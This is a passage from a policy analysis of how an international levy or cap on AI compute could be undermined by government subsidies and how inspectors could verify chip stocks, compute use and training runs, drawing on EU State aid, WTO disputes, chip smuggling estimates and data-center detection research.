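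The aid in a loan is harder to measure than the aid in a grant because it depends on what a bank would otherwise have charged. Li (2026), in *China Subsidy Estimates Depend on an Interest-Rate Yardstick*, recalculated the aid in loans to 147 large Chinese companies, changing only the interest rate used for comparison. The estimate based on China's loan prime rate, a reference rate for bank lending, was 5.65 times as large as the one based on the rate at which Chinese banks lend to each other, and 16.68 times as large as the one based on the government bond yield. Li argues that the loan prime rate is too high a benchmark, since almost half of new loans in March 2026 had lower rates.

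Li works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution, and China would like the estimates to be lower. He concedes that the OECD also adjusts for credit risk and guarantees, so its totals would not change by the same multiples. His general point still holds, and it would apply to a compute levy. Suppose a state bank lends $30 billion for the gigawatt site's servers at 3 percent. Debt in the private deal described in the previous section cost 5.75 percent with a guarantee and 8.5 percent without one. The state's loan is worth $825 million in its first year when measured against the lower rate and $1.65 billion when measured against the higher one. The 10 percent levy is $955 million, so the loan offsets either most of the levy or far more than all of it, depending on which rate is used.

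### European Union control of State aid

The European Commission has stronger powers over subsidies than any other international body. A member government that wants to give a company selective help must generally notify the Commission and wait for its approval. If the government pays without approval, the Commission can order it to recover the money from the company, with interest, going back ten years. Governments must list most awards above €100,000 in a public register.

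The Apple case shows that these powers reach far but work slowly. The Commission began asking about Ireland's tax treatment of the company in 2013, and in 2016 it ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion from Apple. Ireland challenged the order in court, won in 2020 and lost the final appeal in September 2024. The process took 11 years, long enough for an AI company to buy, use and scrap one or two generations of chips.

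For state investments, the Commission asks whether a private investor would have accepted the same terms. For tax breaks, it asks what the company would have paid under the normal rules. In 2022 the EU's highest court annulled the Commission's order to Luxembourg over the carmaker Fiat's taxes, because the Commission had compared them with a standard of its own instead of with Luxembourg's tax law.

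The system has exceptions that would matter for a levy. A tax cut open to every company usually isn't State aid, however much one company gains from it. Governments can withhold information they consider essential to their security, and they have more freedom to support arms production. The Commission also approves a great deal of aid, including the compensation for carbon costs in electricity described earlier. It reviews aid to limit distortions of competition between European companies, so it can approve a subsidy that partly cancels a carbon price.

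These powers exist because 27 countries accept the rulings of a common court and would lose a lot by leaving the union. The United States and China share no such court, and neither seems likely to let a foreign official order it to reclaim money from its leading AI company.

### The attempt to compare military budgets

Governments have tried once before to limit each other's spending on a dangerous activity. In September 1973 the Soviet Union proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council cut their military budgets by 10 percent and give part of the savings to developing countries. The General Assembly adopted the proposal that December by 83 votes to 2, with 38 abstentions, and created a committee to distribute the money. Four of the five permanent members refused to join, and the committee never formally met, according to a United Nations history of the negotiations.

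The United States abstained because there was no standard way to measure military spending and nobody could verify the cuts. The United Nations' *Reduction of military budgets* records that earlier proposals had run into the same problems of definition, comparison and verification.

Mexico suggested solving the measurement problem first. UN experts designed a standard form in 1976, with columns for land, naval, air and other forces and rows for costs such as pay, equipment and research. Fourteen countries took part in a trial, none of them from the Soviet bloc, and in 1980 the General Assembly asked every member to fill in the form each year.

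The experts then had to make the figures comparable. In 1982 they found that exchange rates were unsuitable because they don't reflect how many soldiers or tanks a currency buys at home. Each country would need a separate price index for its military. Another group spent 1983 to 1985 building such indexes, but the United Nations' *Reduction of Military Budgets* (1986) could cover only the countries that had agreed to take part.

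Western governments wanted comparable figures before they would negotiate cuts. The Soviet Union wanted the cuts first and called the technical work a way of delaying them. Both positions had some logic. A government can't sensibly promise to match a cut it can't measure, and a secretive government loses something valuable when it discloses its spending, even if no cut follows.

The dispute delayed agreement on a set of principles until 1989. By then the Cold War was ending, and the idea of negotiated budget cuts went no further, according to a United Nations (2010) assessment written with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The form remained in use as a voluntary transparency measure. During the 1980s, an average of 23 of the nearly 160 UN members filled it in each year.

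Becker (1977), in *Soviet proposals for international reduction of military budgets*, argued that limits on spending require at least as much information as limits on weapons, and probably more. Satellites and other remote sensors can count missile silos but cannot measure spending. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting numbers of missiles in the same period. In 1982, the UN experts advised that inspectors checking a budget agreement would also have to count physical things such as soldiers and equipment.

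In one respect, the comparison with military budgets overstates how hard a compute levy would be to verify. Governments keep military budgets secret because secrecy is useful in war, while most AI companies are private businesses that have to show their accounts to investors and tax agencies. But the governments that matter most for AI increasingly treat it as a military technology, and they would probably guard the budgets of their AI programs in the same way.

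### Writing the subsidies into the promise

A treaty could define the levy net of subsidies. Each government would then promise that its companies pay, say, $40 per unit of compute after subtracting all aid that grows with use. A government that paid a subsidy of $30 per unit would have to charge a levy of $70. It could no longer claim compliance by citing only the rate in its tax law.

The definition works only to the extent that inspectors can find the aid. In the earlier example, a hidden subsidy of $30 raised the company's use from 40 units to 70. Suppose inspectors discover $10 of it, and the government responds by raising the levy to $50. The company now pays an effective price of $40 and uses 60 units, still 50% more than the treaty intended.

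Inspectors might do better to start with the company. Under an international version of Senator Moreno's bill, a company would declare its government aid along with its compute, and pay the levy plus the value of the aid. Managers who left something out would be filing a false tax return, which executives fear more than a treaty. But the government that gave the aid also runs the tax agency that would have to prosecute them.

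Another option is to ban specific subsidies, such as electricity discounts for data centers or tax exemptions for AI servers. Inspectors would then only need to find out whether a program exists, since a banned subsidy is a breach whatever its size. They could avoid disputes about interest rates and private investors.

The closest precedent is the WTO agreement on fishing subsidies, which took effect in September 2025. It bans subsidies for illegal fishing and for fishing overexploited stocks, with some exceptions. The WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026) reports that members examined the first notifications in October 2026. There is therefore little evidence yet of how well the bans work. Negotiators left the wider category of subsidies for boats and fuel to later talks. These subsidies most resemble cheap chips and electricity,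 because they pay for more capacity and more use.

A list also encourages governments to invent forms of aid that aren't on it, as several did with refundable credits under the minimum tax. A treaty could instead ban all aid to companies with large amounts of compute, except for a few permitted kinds. Each government would then have to defend its programs in advance, much as EU members do. The parties would still have to settle what counts as aid. General measures, such as the US deduction for equipment, would be the hardest to classify, because thousands of companies outside AI use them too.

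Somebody also has to rule on breaches, and the WTO's experience is discouraging. Its appeals body has not functioned since 2019 because members failed to agree on new judges. A country that loses a case can now stop the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that nobody will hear. The WTO's head of legal affairs said countries have done this 25 times, though many losing countries choose not to, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

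Even the definition of a subsidy can stay unsettled for decades. Companies have received free permits under the EU's carbon market since 2005. TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the WTO set up a panel, at Russia's request, to decide whether some of those permits are an illegal export subsidy.

### Peer review and countervailing duties

Aldy and colleagues proposed regular reviews by an international body for carbon taxes. Such reviews would be easier to organize for AI in one way, because a few dozen companies own most of the world's advanced chips and reviewers could study each company closely instead of sampling an entire economy. They could read company accounts using the OECD's method and also question the government.

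Reviewers would still need a common unit for comparing aid. Climate officials had not agreed on one by 2022, when IMF and OECD staff proposed converting each country's policies into an equivalent carbon price and outlined the research needed. A conversion for compute would involve fewer kinds of policy, but it would also require agreement on the method.

Reviews are also slow when governments have no reason to hurry. According to the WTO, its subsidies committee was still examining Russia's report for 2019 at its October 2026 meeting. Most of the chips an AI company bought in 2019 would be obsolete by now. Reviewers of a compute levy would have to finish within months, which they could do only if the treaty set deadlines and penalties for missing them.

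Under the law on countervailing duties, when a government withholds information, the importing country may base its decision on whatever facts it has, which are often unfavorable to the exporter. A levy treaty could adopt the same rule. If a company's loan agreement were missing, reviewers would assume generous terms and raise the levy accordingly. This would give governments a reason to disclose, although a government might still accept a higher levy to keep a military program secret.

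Countervailing duties are poorly suited to AI because the WTO's rules on them cover goods, while AI companies mostly sell services over the internet, and the WTO's agreement on services has no equivalent rules. Taxing foreign AI services at the border would also go against a long-standing practice. From 1998 until March 2026, WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The ban lapsed because they could not agree to renew it, but by May, 60 members had backed a separate agreement that would make it permanent among themselves, the Mail & Guardian reports.

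The EU has found a partial way around this. Since 2023 the Commission has been able to investigate subsidies that foreign governments give to companies active in the EU, including service companies. These companies must report foreign support before they make large acquisitions or bid for large public contracts. In 2024 the Commission examined a takeover by e&, a telecommunications company controlled by the United Arab Emirates, and found that e& had an unlimited state guarantee. It approved the takeover on condition that the guarantee be removed, and e& agreed because it wanted the deal. The Commission would not have this leverage over a national AI champion that sold only at home or worked mainly for its own government.

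### Collecting the levy from chip makers

Another remedy is to take collection away from most governments. Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them, along with those of AMD, Google and Amazon. If the levy were charged on each chip as it left one of a few factories, only a few companies would have to pay it. If the rate were the same everywhere, the collector wouldn't need to know where a chip was going.

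The US government has tried something similar, for reasons unrelated to restraint. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China in return for export licences. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids charging for licence applications. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a rule requiring the payment.

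In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the sales. The government solved the legal problem in January 2026 with an import tariff. The chips come from Taiwan and have to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China, so the government charges 25 percent when they enter the United States. Under American law, the government normally refunds almost all of an import duty when the goods leave again, so such a tariff raises little money unless the government withholds the refund.

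The tariff on a $30,000 chip is $7,500, none of which goes to the Chinese government. To restore the old price for its companies, the government would have to pay $7,500 a chip out of its own budget, as a government would under the international agency that Hoel considered.

The arrangement has produced little evidence about collecting the levy, because few sales followed. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the earlier chip, and in February 2026 Nvidia said it had not yet earned any revenue from H200s licensed for China. The arrangement does show that a government can impose a levy on chips quickly when a company needs its permission to sell.

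The same tariff also shows the weakness of the idea. It exempts chips for data centers in the United States, so American companies do not pay it. If a treaty removed the exemption, the US government could still return the money. On $30 billion of servers for a gigawatt site, a 25 percent levy would come to $7.5 billion, and a 20 percent tax credit on the total price of $37.5 billion would return all of it. Such a credit would have a precedent, since the United States already offers a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories.

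Collecting the tax in Taiwan would remove that advantage, as long as Taiwan passed the proceeds to an international fund that returned them by a fixed formula. The US government would then have to pay for any refund itself, as China would. But the US would first have to accept a tax on its largest companies that it neither collected nor controlled.

Some chips would still escape a levy collected at the factory. Huawei's chips are made in China, where the government would collect the levy and could also refund it. Owners of chips already in use would pay nothing, however heavily they used them, because those chips have already left the factory.

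### A levy that rises with compute

The remaining remedy is to adjust the levy based on each country's total compute, without measuring subsidies. Each country would have a benchmark, and if its companies together exceeded it, their levy would rise the following year. Switzerland has used a version of this for its carbon levy on heating fuels. The law raised the levy when the country missed emission targets, and after several misses the levy had risen from 12 francs per ton in 2008 to 120 francs in 2022.

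Suppose the benchmark in the earlier example is 40 units, and the $40 levy rises by $1 for every unit used above that. Inspectors find that the company in each of two countries uses 70 units. In the first country, the government is honest, but a discovery has made compute worth $30 a unit more to the company. In the second, the government is paying a hidden subsidy of $30 a unit. Inspectors can't tell the two cases apart, but they don't need to, because the levy rises to $70 in both.

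| | Honest country, higher demand | Subsidy stays at $30 | Subsidy rises with the levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in year 1 | 70 units | 70 units | 70 units |
| Levy in year 2 | $70 | $70 | $70 |
| Effective price in year 2 | $90 | $60 | $30 |
| Use in year 2 | 40 units | 40 units | 70 units |
| Levy in year 3 | $70 | $70 | $100 |

The rule raises the levy until it offsets any existing subsidy or any subsidy that a legislature cannot change quickly. Use falls back to 40 units even though nobody has identified the subsidy. This would solve much of the problem of old programs, such as Virginia's sales-tax exemption.

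A determined government could still raise its subsidy each year by as much as the levy. The higher levy receipts would fund the subsidy, so keeping use at 70 units would cost the government no more in the fifth year, at a levy of $160, than in the first. But its position would become harder to explain, because a company that used as much compute at a levy of $160 as at $40 would either have been extraordinarily lucky with its research every year or be getting the money back.

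The parties could treat such a record as a breach, or require the country to pay a fixed sum abroad for each unit above the benchmark. If the payment were $30 a unit, equal to the harm abroad, the government in the example would prefer to stop at 40 units. In either case, the country's obligation would depend on how many units its companies had used. Inspectors would not need to examine its budget, state banks or defense contracts, but they would have to measure its compute, including any it had not declared.

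## Checking the quantity of compute

Inspectors have a better chance of measuring how much a country computes than what its companies pay for it. Compute needs equipment that is hard to make and house. A large AI data center can draw as much electricity as a city, and nearly all of it turns into heat, so the site needs cooling equipment large enough to see in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists 96 sites with a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

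Chip production is concentrated at every stage. TSMC manufactures and packages most advanced AI chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines. Inspectors at these companies could count chips before they spread around the world. The companies could also withhold new chips from a country that broke the agreement. Its existing chips would keep working, but if they last three to seven years, as assumed earlier, the country would start to lose compute within a few years.

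Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and checking what declared chips do. They expect tracking and checking to still work fairly well if the parties set a much lower limit on compute. The search for hidden chips would fail first, because smaller sites look like ordinary buildings.

### Tracking new chips

Under the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. The parties refuse transfers to anywhere else by default and halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough today, because in the worst case governments could stop production at a handful of plants. They consider a secret factory for advanced chips infeasible for now, given its size and complexity.

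Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect chip tracking to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers. Scher and colleagues add that even classified government programs have probably bought chips through channels that investigators can trace.

The quantity of compute is hardest to check in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power there, at least by rated speed. To count Huawei's chips, foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, and China would surely ask for the same access to TSMC. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

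Tracking every chip through paperwork after it leaves the factory is also impractical, because Nvidia sells through server builders, distributors and resellers in many countries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) therefore proposes that auditors trace a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping records and the receiving data center's books. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips until the end of their working lives.

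A sample can be surprisingly small. If a share s of all chips has gone missing and auditors look for n chips chosen at random, the chance that they discover at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − s)^n

If 3 percent of chips are missing, a random sample of 100 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If a hidden site held 10,000 of the world's 20 million chips, or 0.05 percent, auditors would need to sample about 6,000 for the same chance. An international agency could manage that many checks.

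An accurate register would help auditors more than a larger sample, because ordinary mistakes in the records could account for most of the missing chips. If 1 percent of the records were wrong for innocent reasons, auditors would fail to find about 60 of the 6,000 chips because of these errors and about three because of the hidden site. They would have to explain nearly all of these cases before they could accuse anyone.

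### Smuggled chips as a test

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the amount smuggled gives some idea of how well current tracking works. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's, and an inspector who relied on records of legal sales would have missed it.

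Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undiscovered cases gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, which gave 700,000. The similarity of the two results is reassuring, although they rely on some of the same cases.

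The estimate depends most on what share of smuggling investigators have found. Epoch AI assumes between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion. If investigators had found 80 percent, the 300,000 known H100-equivalents would imply a total of 375,000. If they had found 10 percent, the total would be 3 million. These figures leave out the adjustment for false allegations. Epoch AI says it cannot choose between these rates with confidence on the available evidence.

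Other estimates vary at least as much. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, the research firm SemiAnalysis puts the restricted Nvidia hardware in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. The outlet converts this to between 1.5 million and 2.1 million chips, depending on the model, but SemiAnalysis has not published a chip count. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Nvidia has called smuggling insignificant and cited a figure of less than half a percent from recent court cases. Court cases cover only smuggling that prosecutors know about, so Nvidia's figure is closer to a minimum than an estimate.

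Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee in December 2026 that smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips into China. He blamed a supply chain too complicated to follow and said the chips came from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Congress is considering further export controls, including the Chip Security Act.

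Simple comparisons between records have revealed several discrepancies:

- China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.
- US officials say that OBON, a Bangkok company that allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of AI servers, did not have enough data-center space to run them, as Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports. Nvidia replied that a start-up's plans for growth are no cause for suspicion.
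- The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own count found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China and was still investigating.

A treaty could require such comparisons for every large purchase. It could also create a register of chips, which export controls have lacked, and give inspectors access to the buyer's country. Selling smuggled chips is legal within China, but a treaty that included China could change that. These are reasons to expect leakage below 3 percent. But most known smuggling cases involve private middlemen, and a government hiding chips would be harder to catch because it would control its own customs service and police.

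### Finding chips that already exist

When a treaty took effect, owners would declare most of their chips, and inspectors would have to find the rest. The world stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips mentioned earlier seems to be measured in H100-equivalents rather than actual chips, since Epoch AI says Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the world total.

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster.

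These estimates are not precise enough for a treaty, so inspectors would need to count the hardware itself. Epoch AI infers ownership from sales revenue, company statements and analysts' estimates. Its *Changelog* (2026) reports that an error corrected in April 2026 had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled to China.

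Knowing a chip's owner also does not reveal its location. In the data Koopmanschap and Barten used, the sites Epoch AI had identified housed only 15 percent of the stock. Epoch AI has since raised its coverage to 45 percent as of November 6, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent, according to its *Methodology*. It did so using news reports, building permits and satellite images, without any power to inspect sites. Much of the missing compute was therefore at sites researchers had not yet examined, rather than at secret ones. Epoch AI still warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

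Satellite searches rely mainly on spotting cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site, with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Operators typically cool a site this size with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-meter container.

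Joshua Clymer tested this in 2025 with a program that classifies satellite images. It recognized every data center in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The study therefore does not show whether the program can recognize data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The 10-megawatt limit rests on this single open study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than independent researchers.

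Cooling equipment is not always visible at larger sites either. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips. It has still identified some by comparing them with Amazon buildings it already knew.

If utilities cooperated, electricity records could help inspectors choose which sites to visit, but a large, steady load wouldn't prove that a site contains AI chips. Data centers draw steady power day and night, as do aluminum smelters, cold-storage warehouses and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with an estimated capacity of more than 10 gigawatts.

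The table combines these limits with the time each site would need for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, assuming H100s at 40 percent of peak speed. The counts are estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten take or derive from earlier research.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Data centers worldwide above this power | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | about 1,325 to 30,000 | 10 months |
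| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | 8 years |

Fifty teams that each inspected one site a week could visit 1,325 data centers in about six months, but would need more than 11 years to visit 30,000. Both counts are probably too low, because they leave out many Chinese sites and data centers that companies run for themselves.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents hidden by a government or company, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. A site of 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete 10^25 FLOP in three days and 10^27 FLOP, the highest proposed limit on a training run, in about ten months. Rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers might help inspectors find hidden sites, since large sites need many workers.

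### Checking what declared chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can count them, seal the equipment and install cameras to make sure nothing leaves. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access. But a treaty may also restrict what the chips do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a typical rule, under which declared chips may run existing models but may not carry out large-scale training.

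Training a model leaves different traces inside a data center than running one does, because the thousands of chips training a model constantly exchange updates to it. This traffic stays on the internal network, so inspectors would need sensors inside the building. Baker and colleagues propose comparing network logs with the traffic that the declared work should produce, and attaching sensors to record the chips' power use. If a company were secretly running something else, its declared work might seem unusually slow, or its chips might use more power than that work required.

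The sensors' accuracy would determine which limits inspectors could enforce. If inspectors could measure chip activity to within 5 percent at a site with 10,000 H100s, they might miss the work of 500 chips. Those chips would take about two months to perform 10^24 FLOP and more than a year and a half to perform 10^25. At a site with a million H100s, the same 5 percent is 50,000 chips, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in six days. The largest sites would therefore require much more accurate measurements.

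Inspectors could also repeat some of the declared work. In a method that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, a developer saves copies of a model during training and records the data and settings it used between them. An inspector reruns the training from one saved copy and checks whether the result matches the next. If a developer divided a run into 1,000 segments and falsified 5 percent of them, rerunning 60 chosen at random would give inspectors about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one falsified segment. The check would use about 6 percent as much compute as the original run.

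Rerunning can show that a company did the work it declared, but not that it did nothing else. Inspectors would therefore also need the sensors to check that the declared work accounts for all the time and power the chips used.

Chips could do some of the measuring. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and power use. But engineers designed these counters to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's control software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) therefore rates them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. A stronger design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors every instruction sent to the chip. Existing chips do not have this processor, so inspectors would need other methods for years even if manufacturers started adding it now.

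Companies will also resist letting foreign inspectors see their models, training data and customers' messages. Baker and colleagues propose having secured chips analyze the measurements, so that inspectors learn whether the company has complied without seeing its secrets. Both governments would first have to trust those chips. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies they describe still need to be built or rigorously tested. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether sensors outside the chip could cover every case.

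If these methods failed, inspectors could still turn the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this as a last resort because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one place and inspectors can easily confirm that it stays off. The threat of a shutdown would give a government a strong reason to cooperate with less drastic checks, since a company with idle chips loses money every day. But it works only against declared chips, and only if the government that hosts them honors the agreement.

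### Which cap is easiest to check

A cap on the stock of chips is the easiest to verify, because inspectors only have to count hardware and the company can keep its models and data secret. Satellites can provide a rough check between visits. About 80 percent of Epoch AI's estimates of a site's computing power supply fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These estimates are accurate enough to detect that a site has doubled in size, but not that it has grown by 10 percent.

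To enforce a cap on total use, inspectors also have to know how much the chips run. Average power use is typically 60 to 80 percent of a site's capacity, according to Epoch AI, so an inspector who assumed that every chip always ran at full power would overstate consumption by 25 to 67 percent. Electricity meters would correct this, but the number of operations per kilowatt-hour still depends on the type of chip and the task. The parties could avoid part of this problem by capping chip-hours, weighted by chip type, instead of FLOP.

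Checking a cap on a single training run requires all of this information and also a record of which work belongs to which model. A developer may train a model in stages over several months, on chips it rents from different cloud companies. The treaty would have to say whether abandoned attempts and later improvements count toward the total, and inspectors would have to recognize them in the records.

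Public data are also more complete for chip ownership than for compute use. Epoch AI estimates chip ownership for the whole world, but its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers compute use by only five developers. Epoch AI also says it is unclear how the largest technology companies divide their chips among cloud customers, their own AI research and products such as search.

The consequences of a missed site also differ. The table shows what happens if inspectors miss one with 100,000 H100-equivalents, out of a world stock of 20.2 million.

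| Cap | What inspectors have to know | Effect of the missed site |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of chips | Number and type of chips | Raises the world stock by 0.5% |
| Total use | Also how long and how hard the chips run | Raises total use by about 0.5% |
| Single training run | Also which work belongs to which model | Can exceed a limit of 10^25 FLOP in three days |

A global cap on chips or total use can therefore be verified even if a few sites are missed, but a cap on training runs cannot. A missed site is equally dangerous whichever cap applies. If one large training run is enough to cause a catastrophe, a 99.5 percent accurate count of the world's chips may not prevent it. The count would be more useful against a general race, in which each country expands its compute because it believes the others are doing the same.

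Errors matter more in national figures than in the world total. At the end of 2025, the smuggled chips raised the world stock by only about 3 percent but China's by more than half. If the treaty gave each country its own limit, China's partners would care about the increase in China's stock.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Even if inspectors counted every operation correctly, a fixed cap would restrain less each year as algorithms improved. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Their data cover 2012 to 2023, so the current pace may differ.

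At that rate, a model that takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 FLOP in two years. A stock frozen at 20 million H100-equivalents could then do as much training as 160 million can now. To keep the permitted capabilities constant, the parties would have to cut a limit on training runs by about 65 percent a year, or by 45 or 81 percent at the ends of the range.

The parties could write a schedule of reductions into the treaty, but they would have trouble agreeing on the pace. Companies keep their best methods secret, and a government that wanted a looser limit could argue for the slowest plausible pace. Each reduction would also bring more companies and universities under the rules, which would make enforcement more expensive.

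A cap may slow this erosion somewhat. Researchers test new methods by running experiments, and a strict limit on the stock of chips or their total use would leave less compute for those experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also proposes that inspectors review training on monitored chips for new methods. This could keep an important discovery out of the largest data centers, but someone with a hidden site could still use it.

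As chips perform more operations per watt, a hidden site that stays below 10 megawatts can also hold more compute. At the Colossus 2 data center, each megawatt of computing equipment already provides about 1,175 H100-equivalents, more than the 1,000 assumed here. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that new training methods need less communication between chips. Developers could then spread a training run over several small sites or use consumer graphics cards, which most of the proposed tracking systems would not cover.

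As algorithms improve, sites too small for satellites to detect can train capable models faster. A site with 1,000 H100s, too small for Clymer's program to recognize, would need about ten months today to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. If algorithms keep improving at the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the same site could train an equally capable model in about five weeks two years from now.

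## Levies and caps compared when enforcement is imperfect

In the earlier example, a subsidy of $30 a unit canceled most of a $40 levy and raised the company's use from 40 units to 70. Suppose the treaty had instead capped the country's compute at 40 units, and the government had sold 40 permits. The company values the last of these units at $60 and pays $20 to produce it, so it will pay $40 for the permit. If the government then subsidizes each unit by $30, the company will pay $70 for the permit, but its use will stay at 40 units.

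The subsidy doesn't help the company, which receives $1,200 from the government and pays $1,200 more for its permits. If the government had given the permits away, the company would keep the $1,200 but still wouldn't have a permit for a forty-first unit.

A tax on activity that is already capped is just as ineffective. Some European governments tax carbon in sectors that the EU's carbon market already covers, and *The Potential Role for Carbon Pricing in Reducing European Deficits* notes that these taxes do not reduce emissions overall. The tax lowers what companies will pay for permits, but the cap still determines their total emissions.

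Hinterlang, Jäger and colleagues (2024), economists at Germany's central bank, found a similar pattern when they simulated the 2022 energy crisis in *The effects of government support measures intended to curb strong price increases*. They used a model of the German economy with 53 sectors, all of which need imported gas, to compare two kinds of aid to companies after a jump in the gas price. One guaranteed the old price for 70 percent of a sector's previous gas consumption. The other paid companies a fixed sum based on the same 70 percent.

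When the model let Germany import as much gas as it wanted at the new price, the guarantee led companies to use much more gas. When the supply was fixed, the guarantee pushed the gas price up further. Most of the public money went to foreign gas suppliers, and the cost to the government rose sharply. The fixed payments did not have this effect because companies still saved the full market price on any gas they did not use.

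The result comes from a simulation and depends on the assumption that companies respond to the average price of gas. The company in the compute example responds to the price of the next unit, so a guarantee that covers only the first 70 percent would be a lump sum to it. Hinterlang and colleagues accept that the two kinds of aid would then have more similar effects. The simulation therefore supports the narrower point that a subsidy will raise the price if it encourages buying and the quantity cannot grow.

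Hinterlang and colleagues suggest that their findings may also apply to microchips. If chip factories were already at full capacity, a government that subsidized chips would mostly raise their price, and its companies could get more chips only by outbidding foreign companies. World compute would not rise until manufacturers expanded. A chip shortage could therefore limit the damage from an offset levy for a while, even without a treaty.

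A government that has promised other countries to limit use to a set quantity could still do so with a levy at home. In the example, a $40 levy would hold use at 40 units. If the government also paid a $30 subsidy, it would have to raise the levy to $70 to meet its target.

### When a subsidy reaches hidden compute

A cap restrains only the compute that inspectors can find. Without a subsidy, a company that secretly runs a forty-first unit gains $40, the price of the permit it didn't buy. If the government's $30 subsidy also reaches hidden compute, the gain rises to $70.

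Some subsidies reach hidden compute automatically. A utility can sell cheap electricity to data centers, and a retailer can leave sales tax off a server, without knowing whether the owner has declared the chips to foreign inspectors. A payment for each permit used would not reach undeclared chips unless the government was helping to hide them.

Suppose the fine for each hidden unit is $400 and inspectors find one in ten, so the expected penalty is $40. Without the subsidy, the company gains nothing by hiding units. With the subsidy, the first hidden unit is worth $70 and each further one $1 less, so the company hides 30.

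| | Use under a $40 levy | Use under a cap of 40 units |
|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 40 | 40 |
| $30 subsidy on declared compute only | 70 | 40 |
| $30 subsidy on all compute, declared or hidden | 70 | 70 |

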